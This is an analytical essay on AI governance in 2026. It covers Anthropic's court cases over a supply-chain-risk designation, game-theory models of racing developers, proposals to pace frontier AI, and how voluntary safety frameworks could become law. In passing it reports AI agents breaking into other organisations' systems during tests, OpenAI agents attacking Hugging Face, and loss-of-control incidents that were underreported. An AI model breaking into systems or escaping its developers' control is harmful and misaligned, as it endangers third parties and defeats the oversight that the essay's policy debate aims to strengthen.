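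The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive told customers that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

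The department's defenders argue that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Amodei agreed that private companies don't make military decisions, but he objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. The cases were about the penalties the department imposed, not its freedom to buy from another supplier, which nobody disputed.

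On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had acted without giving it a hearing, and had misused a 2010 law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior official was still negotiating a contract with the company and told Amodei that they were "very close".

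On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2010 law requires "an adversary", but the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", but said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

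The majority also relied on evidence that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. It thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might fail to engage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a US company openly building safety restrictions into its products was a different matter.

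On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling blocks the wider penalties.

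The two disputed uses are not themselves catastrophic risks, but the ruling matters for such risks because developers also train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If the ruling stands, a developer can be excluded from defence work for training its model to refuse a request, whatever the reason for the refusal. Companies that want government contracts would then have a reason to build in fewer limits. People who would put corporate governance first therefore have a stake in what governments do, even if they expect no useful legislation.

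### What restraint would have changed

The government did all of this without a new AI law. It acted against Anthropic under procurement statutes from 2010 and 2018, and it used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June. If Congress doesn't legislate on AI, officials keep these powers and decide how to apply them to AI, while companies still make most decisions about training. Preventing government harm therefore sometimes requires legislation. Anthropic won in California partly because Congress had defined a supply chain risk narrowly in 2010 and required officials to consider less intrusive measures first.

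The damage in these cases came from officials who could act quickly, with little process and on shifting grounds. The President announced the ban on Anthropic in a social media post, and officials lifted the June restrictions within weeks. Karnofsky feared rules that would outlive the reasons for them. That remains a fair worry about statutes, but it wasn't the main problem here either. The normal legislative process, which makes laws slow to repeal, would also have made these actions harder to take.

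Karnofsky's point about ignorance is also somewhat weaker than it was in early 2023. Developers have since caught their own agents breaking into other organisations' systems during tests, so lawmakers have real incidents to work from. They still don't know what a much more capable system would do, but they know enough to require some measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as prompt reporting of these incidents.

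Waiting has risks too. Kapoor warns that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they may later be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. In the earlier calculation, a government raises s, the chance that it can still act well, if it spends the waiting period hiring experts and collecting evidence, and lowers s if it does nothing. Karnofsky's list was mostly about raising s, so he wasn't advising governments to leave AI alone.

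The strongest part of the position is that preventing a harmful act can be worth as much as passing a good one. If a set of state laws removes 2% of catastrophic risk, defeating a moratorium that would block them is worth the same 2%. It is hard to judge how much credit any one campaigner deserves for a Senate vote of 99 to 1. Probably no individual was decisive at the end, but senators often join the winning side once the result is clear, and the contest may have been much closer beforehand.

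Defensive work of this kind needs people who read bills, know the officials involved and can go to court at short notice. Campos conceded a version of this in his exchange with Belfield. People who fear that governments will do harm therefore have a reason to want more people working on national policy, even if they expect little good from it.

Karnofsky later supported more than restraint, and by 2024 he was promoting if-then commitments that companies could adopt voluntarily at first and governments could later enforce.

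## The case that only binding national law can do the job

Some people think the voluntary stage is the weak part of Karnofsky's plan. A company that has promised to delay a launch will be most tempted to break its promise when a rival is about to overtake it. They conclude that only a law binding every frontier developer can reduce catastrophic risk by much. The argument has four premises:

1. Most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it.
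2. Care is costly in a race, because a slower company loses customers, investment and staff.
3. No company can slow its rivals.
4. Only a state can compel all the companies at once.

The first premise describes what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who have no say in the activity that causes it. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, strangers would die and its developer might go out of business. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore take more risk than those strangers would accept, even if it has no competitors.

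*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition can make AI development more dangerous. In the model, teams can gain speed by giving up safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Adding more teams, or more hostility between them, can raise the danger. So can information about how capable each team is, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that giving up a little more safety could put it ahead.

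People inside the companies now make the same argument. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included chief scientists and company co-founders, and they wanted the government to support an international effort.

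In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept them. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he says that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective way to slow progress, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

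### Two developers in a race

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each fast developer adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, in which each developer loses 200.

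If both are careful, each gets 50. If only one is fast, the probability of catastrophe is 5%, so each has an expected loss of 5% × 200 = 10. The fast one gets 80 − 10 = 70 and its careful rival gets 20 − 10 = 10. If both are fast, the probability of catastrophe is 10%, so each gets 50 − 20 = 30.

| One developer's payoff | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 10 |
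| It is fast | 70 | 30 |

A developer gains 20 by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose speed and end up with 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither is wicked or ignorant of the danger.

Voluntary restraint would work only if care cost a developer less in lost business than it saved in the developer's own expected losses. In this example, care costs 30 in lost market share and saves 10. Restraint would pay only if a catastrophe cost the developer more than 600, or if care cost it less than 10 in lost business. Companies readily adopt cheap safeguards because these meet the second condition, so the argument for law concerns expensive ones.

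Care would be the better choice for both developers if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, were above 20. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed 80, which is as much as a developer could win by being the only fast one. If they catch four in five, a fine above 25 is enough. A law with weak inspection therefore needs much larger fines, and the state has to impose them before a catastrophe, since the developer may be unable to pay afterwards.

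The game so far includes only the two developers. Suppose that a catastrophe would also cause outsiders a loss of 10,000. Each fast developer then imposes an expected loss of 500 on them to gain 20 for itself. This both supports and weakens the argument, because a developer that gave outsiders' losses one-twentieth as much weight as its own would count them as 25 and choose to be careful. The managers of a safety-minded company might well care that much.

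But managers also disagree about the danger. A manager might care about outsiders as much as about the company but think that going fast adds only 0.1 points to the probability of catastrophe. By this manager's estimate, being careful saves 10.2 in total and costs 30, so the company goes fast. Good intentions therefore don't help much if the most optimistic developer can set the pace for the rest.

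### Why an agreement between companies might not hold

The companies might solve the problem themselves by agreeing to be careful. If they played the game repeatedly and could see each other's choices, each could threaten to go fast forever if the other cheated. A cheater would gain 20 once and then lose 20 in every later round, so the agreement would hold as long as each company valued the next round at least half as much as the current one. This possibility seriously challenges the fourth premise, and embedded evaluators could help sustain such an agreement by making cheating visible.

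The threat of retaliation does little to deter a company that believes its next model will end the race by giving it a permanent lead. The agreement also fails if the companies can't tell who is cheating, or if a competitor that never signed it enters the race.

Suppose that when both developers are fast, the prize arrives sooner and is worth 150, which they split equally. Each would then get 75 − 20 = 55, more than the 50 it would get if both were careful. Even if the two companies could make any agreement they liked, they would agree to go fast, and the public would bear most of the risk.

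Contracts are stronger than informal agreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to sign contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. The contracts would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't have to slow down alone. But they concede that a contract would bind only laboratories willing to be bound. A laboratory that might lose years of work if it stopped could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another jurisdiction. They therefore think that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute providing for licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

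Companies also risk breaking competition law if they agree to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Even a voluntary deal therefore needs the state's help, but this doesn't show that the state must compel anyone. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, a much smaller step than regulating how companies train models. The exemption would help willing companies coordinate but wouldn't restrain those that refuse to join.

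Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the bank doesn't decide whether its supervisor gets paid, and that a supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. But legal powers don't guarantee that supervision will work. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

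Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this amounts to a reward for care, and a reward above 20 would work as well as a penalty above 20.

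A race to the top is believable for practices that recruits can see and that cost little, but it's much less clear that recruits or customers would make up for losing a large part of the market. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic's example has much force only if the company stays near the front, and that this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He also wants legislation, so even he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

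### What the law would have to require

A law can bind every company without restricting the most dangerous decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency and proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment if the tests showed unacceptable risks. To prevent political favouritism, the law would limit this power to those four dangers.

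This would combine independent verification with a power to stop release. It would help most against misuse and less against loss of control during training. In the game, blocking deployment reduces the prize for moving fast but doesn't prevent the developer from doing so.

By November Amodei was asking for more, in an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier in general and set speed limits so that AI systems never fully take over building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

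The speed limits would constrain what a company does with its unreleased models, so a law that enforced such limits would be a strong measure in Campos's sense. According to Zvi, Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws and presents the five principles as a minimum.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the government. The simplest is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models for users), leaving none for training. Inspectors could check this more easily than whether a training run was careful enough.

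AI Futures Project also claims that the US government could impose pacing today with almost no preparation. One reader's objection, that no law lets anyone do this, is hard to dismiss. When officials forced two Anthropic models offline in June, they used export controls to restrict access to finished models, which is very different from telling a company how to use its own computers. The case for binding law therefore depends on Congress passing new legislation.

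Mistakes in a binding rule also do more harm. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the likely result was that requirements of little importance took up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks weren't on the list. A legislature that makes the same mistake imposes it on every company and, as Karnofsky feared, finds it hard to undo. Supporters of binding law can reduce the problem by writing the goal and enforcement powers into the statute and leaving the technical tests to a regulator, but they then have to trust the regulator with more discretion.

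### Rivals outside the law's reach

The main objection is that a national law binds only some of the developers in the race. If both developers in the game start out fast and one country's law then forces its own developer to be careful, the probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%. But the bound developer's payoff falls from 30 to 10, and its foreign rival's rises from 30 to 70.

In the game, such a law halves the risk by removing one of the two sources of danger, contrary to the common objection that it would achieve nothing because the rival would build the dangerous system anyway. The law would increase the risk only if the rival's contribution rose from 5 points to more than 10 after it took the lead. That could happen if the rival were far less careful than the company the law had slowed, or if a larger market share let it build much more powerful systems.

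Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a harder problem. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, says they trail the best closed models by about four months. If this is right, a model running on anyone's own computer may be able to do in about four months what the best closed models can do today, and someone may have removed its safeguards.

This limits how much time the leaders can gain by slowing down. If they halve their pace while the open developers continue at full speed, the open developers catch up after eight months. By then the leaders have made four months' worth of progress, so they have delayed the frontier by four months. A sharper or gentler slowdown would change the date when the open developers catch up, but the delay would still be four months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities,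 so American companies would lose their lead long before they had gained that much time.

The calculation changes if the followers depend on the leaders. They may learn from the leaders' published research, train on the outputs of their models, or copy ideas once someone has shown that they work. In the same example, if the followers' pace falls by a quarter, the delay doubles to eight months. If it falls by a third, the delay is a full year, and if it falls by half, they never catch up. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that coordinated slowing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but its author calls this speculation. How much the followers depend on the leaders is one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

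The essay also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal progress as much, and so keep their lead. That might help against misuse, but not much against loss of control of AI systems inside the companies.

One question in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* is how much of the proposed regulation the leading laboratories already follow. If they already follow most of it, a law would reduce the US lead very little, but it would also change little at those laboratories. Most of its benefit would come from making less careful laboratories meet the same standard. *Regulate or Compete?* argues that the United States can have safety rules and keep its lead. That is plausible for tests that take a few weeks but much less so for a pause, which would stop the leaders while the followers kept going.

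Company governance faces the same limit. A company that restrains itself loses ground to domestic rivals as well as to foreign and open-weight developers. A national law at least removes the domestic disadvantage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten US firms building frontier systems, so a law would not need to cover many companies to stop the race between them. It would also cover Meta, which Townhall identifies as the American company with the most to lose from rules on open models.

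Supporters of national law have three ways to extend its influence abroad, the first of which is market access. A government can require any company that sells to its citizens to meet its safety rules, wherever the company trained its model. The American state laws already apply to foreign developers on this basis. A developer that wants American or European customers has a strong reason to comply. But a government can't easily inspect a training run in another country, and closing the market doesn't address models that the developer keeps for itself or that people can download for free.

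The second is the supply of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run and might eventually need its approval. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that failed to respond in time might be occupied with undeclared work.

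Belfield acknowledges that this control depends on frontier systems continuing to need huge amounts of computing power in a few visible places. Better algorithms, or ways of training across many sites, would weaken it. Controlling chips also can't help once a model's weights are public, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and nobody can recall the copies.

International agreement also requires national law first, because a government can credibly promise another government only what it can enforce at home. Belfield suggests an international agency that would harmonise and check national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials. States without a certified system of regulation would be unable to import advanced chips. Without an agreement like this, a country that slows its own companies can only hope that others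 will follow.

Governments are a long way from this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for governing open-source AI and the security of its supply chain. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and other Chinese companies contributed to the assessment. The report treats loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk and recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations and check whether developers keep their safety commitments. This suggests that at least some people in China's AI industry would have something to discuss with their American counterparts, though the report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position.

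### Who gains from the law

Critics of Amodei's proposal suspect his motives. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, according to Townhall. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, since a constraint Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. It says Anthropic plays both parts in the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the smugglers and moralists who both wanted to ban the legal sale of alcohol.

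The game shows why this suspicion is difficult to settle. A careful developer gets 10 if its rival is fast, and 50 if the state forces the rival to be careful too. The developer has the same reason to ask for the law whether it fears a catastrophe or only wants more of the market, so the request is poor evidence of its motives. A good law would still be worth passing if those motives were bad.

How the company acts before any law exists is better evidence. In September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies supporting the plan had named a model it would delay, although they all control their own release schedules. Vance, the US vice president, said their requests came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Supporters of binding law can answer that they predicted no company would slow down alone, because one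 that did would get 10 instead of 30. That is fair, but it also excuses a company that never intended to slow down.

Townhall repeats the regulatory capture argument that compliance costs favour large companies, but a revenue threshold like California's largely addresses this. It also complains that Amodei doesn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Liability could help with smaller accidents, but no company can pay more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer little extra reason to prevent a disaster a thousand times worse than one that would already bankrupt it.

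The critics' complaint about the evaluators' independence is stronger. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Under the rules Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, instead of paying their own supervisors, all laboratories would contribute to a common fund run by an independent body. A statute could require this of every company, so the complaint is also a reason to replace the voluntary arrangement with law.

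### When the state is racing too

The fourth premise is that only a state can compel every company to be careful, which doesn't imply that a state would want to. Governments compete for military and economic power, and the two players in the game could just as well be the United States and China. Both might prefer that both be careful, but each would gain by going fast whatever the other did, and no higher authority could fine them.

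Both governments reacted to Amodei's September proposal in this spirit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A law written by officials who think this way might exempt military projects or require companies to support them. It might also combine light safety rules with large subsidies for faster development. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that military and intelligence programmes pose the greatest danger of irreversible harm, and that the public is least likely to see any record of them.

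Amodei's position contains some of the same tension. He says pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his June essay he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. This might give the coalition enough of a lead to slow down safely, but it might also convince other countries that they have to go as fast as they can.

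States have some advantages over companies in escaping a race. They expect to deal with each other for decades, which makes retaliation a more credible threat, and they can admit each other's inspectors without raising antitrust concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites. After the Chinese president's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but each government now needs a way to learn of incidents at its own companies so that it can report them.

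## The case for company practice as a step towards law

A legislature that wants AI developers to be careful has to specify what that involves, and in 2023 nobody could have said with much confidence. Companies hadn't settled how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or which safeguards were practical. Some people think voluntary measures are most useful for working this out. A few companies try a practice, others copy it, and legislators then require it of everyone, including companies that would never have adopted it themselves. On this view, work inside companies is also early work on legislation.

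Holden Karnofsky developed this idea more fully than most. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to pause under certain conditions, and that this agreement would make well-designed regulation easier to get. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposed that companies first make such commitments voluntarily. Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the first safety frameworks. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause even if other companies did not. When Anthropic published it in February 2026, he explained what he had wanted frameworks to achieve.

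### Three goals for safety frameworks

One goal was to put pressure on the company itself. A company that has publicly promised a safeguard for a capability will be embarrassed if it reaches the capability without the safeguard, so staff who want the safeguard can point to the promise. Karnofsky thinks this worked when Anthropic tried to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them in production, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Work like this often stalls because each team has other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as robust without something like the framework, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

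The pressure also had bad effects. Once its models became capable enough, Anthropic's old policy would have required it to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. But the company that would have had to put the safeguard in place was also deciding whether it was needed, which is a good reason to give that decision to someone else.

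Karnofsky also wanted frameworks to be a testbed for policy. If several developers already use a safeguard, legislators know it is feasible, and opponents can't easily claim that it would cripple the industry. He hoped that voluntary practice would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, though it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. By February 2026, he thought that a requirement to have a framework was a substantial part of the most promising laws, but that none came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

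A reader replied that the European Union's code of practice already does something similar, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is only a partial answer, since each company uses its own framework to judge those risks.

The remaining goal was a shared understanding of the risks. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky noticed that when colleagues later suggested changes, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update.

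The evidence was less conclusive than Karnofsky had hoped. Anthropic had introduced the protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time. That is a problem for anyone who expects company testing to persuade legislators, because the tests may not show clear danger until very late.

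### Escape clauses

Karnofsky says that making companies pause on their own was never a core goal of the frameworks, although many people thought it was. His reason is that a cautious company that stops may let less cautious ones take the lead. METR's original proposal therefore suggested an escape clause. A company could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and prioritising protective measures.

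In 2024, Karnofsky suggested a looser version in which a company could stop following its commitments if another developer that wasn't following them was close to building more capable models.

A company whose commitment has an escape clause promises to be careful only as long as its competitors are. If three of the four leading companies adopt frameworks with the looser clause and the fourth refuses, all three are free to go fast when the fourth is about to overtake them. The commitments therefore work best when every serious competitor has made them, and only law can reliably bring that about.

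Invoking the clause might help produce the law, since a government would find it hard to ignore a company that said its own work was unsafe. Karnofsky no longer expects this to work. He thinks that while the evidence remains in the grey zone, the announcement would look like crying wolf, and other developers would learn that they could drop inconvenient commitments without consequences.

### The dispute over the theory of change

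Karnofsky's explanation started a long argument in the comments. One participant, who had defended the frameworks in an earlier post, agreed that people should now have less faith in this theory of change, which had always depended heavily on the frameworks becoming regulation. The participant now considered that "extremely unlikely to happen". The new version of Anthropic's policy relied on transparency instead.

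A critic thought the strategy had been a mistake from the start, because people worried about AI could have told policymakers in 2023 that progress was already too fast and asked them to limit the computing power used for training. The critic guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had instead moved to evaluations and conditional commitments. Another participant thought this overstated the shift, because many researchers had kept working on reducing or understanding misalignment.

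Karnofsky replied that there was much less political will to slow AI down than he and many others had hoped. He accepted that some of the original hopes for the frameworks now looked untenable, but thought the same evidence was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause, for which he had seen almost no support. The critic had never expected much support and thought there was, if anything, slightly more than they had predicted in 2023.

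Low demand for a slowdown doesn't show that advocacy would have failed, because most of the field wasn't advocating a slowdown. Another reader argued that political will depends partly on what leading developers say, so Anthropic could have increased it by saying that a pause was possible and desirable. But an earlier campaign would have had to persuade legislators without citing the AI break-ins of 2026.

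The participants also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The critic did not object to Karnofsky's own statements about escape clauses, but reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. Another reader was astonished that people had written so much about the change without mentioning the financial interests involved. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has an interest in the company's success.

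By December 2026, "extremely unlikely" looked too strong. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. None of this is law yet, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation in Washington has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

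Karnofsky's theory explains some of this. Leading companies had already agreed to independent evaluators before California proposed to require them. But the limit on computing power is hard to see as the next step from voluntary practice, because it would restrict work that companies want to expand. Wiblin also describes a massive voter backlash against AI. Some of the proposals' content seems to have come from company practice, but much of the political will came from elsewhere.

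In the invented figures used earlier to compare the two routes, one extra person removed 0.002 percentage points of catastrophic risk by working on company practice, and 0.004 by working on a law that would remove 40% of the risk. If the person working on company practice also raises the law's chances of passing by x points, this removes a further 0.4x. The two people then do equal good if x is 0.005, which is half as much as the person working directly on the law raises its chances.

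But x could be negative if legislators conclude that the companies already have the problem under control. If x is −0.005, the harm to the law's prospects cancels the good done inside the company. A law based on existing company practice might also be weaker. If it would remove only 15% of the risk, x would have to be about 0.013 for company work to match direct work on the stronger law. The case for a single sequence therefore depends on company practice making law much more likely without making it much weaker.

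### How promises become binding

The simplest way to combine the two routes is to legally require companies to follow their own published frameworks, as California and New York do. Legislators then don't have to choose technical thresholds, which the companies understand better. But stricter promises create more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise it to promise less. A company can also revise its framework so that it no longer requires a pause. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had done this. To stop companies from weakening their promises, the law must set its own minimum standard or let someone outside the company reject an inadequate framework.

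Public authorities can also attach conditions to a company's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. They used this leverage to obtain 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged them to block the restructuring.

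In the campaign's view, the most important concession is that directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule is in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit also has the exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors, as Mondaq explains, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

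These conditions are binding, and neither state had to pass an AI law to obtain them. But they work only if people at the nonprofit are willing to overrule the company. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. When the deal was announced, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, were not on the company's board, but two directors can't outvote the others.

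Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". The deal also improved on OpenAI's original plan, which, according to Not For Private Gain, would have left a separate nonprofit doing philanthropic work with no explicit connection to AI safety.

The agreement did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had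 lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta's case relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so if he wins, a voluntary promise will have had legal force without an AI statute. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

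The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count them differently. Bonta is also asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter much more than the penalties. As with laws that enforce frameworks, a win could lead companies to promise less in public.

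Licensed private auditors offer another way to turn practice into law. Developers have already invited outside organisations to test their models. A government could make this testing compulsory, decide which organisations are qualified to do it, and revoke the licences of auditors that are too lenient. Karnofsky's account shows why state involvement would help. Anthropic wanted reviewers without even the appearance of a conflict of interest, but many of its employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. A licensing body could set and enforce rules on such ties, though strict rules might leave few qualified organisations to choose from.

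### What the companies proposed

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026. On 30 November, both it and Anthropic published proposals for controlling progress at the frontier.

Amodei's outline is the more specific of the two. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would carry out the required tests, and the government could block training as well as release. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

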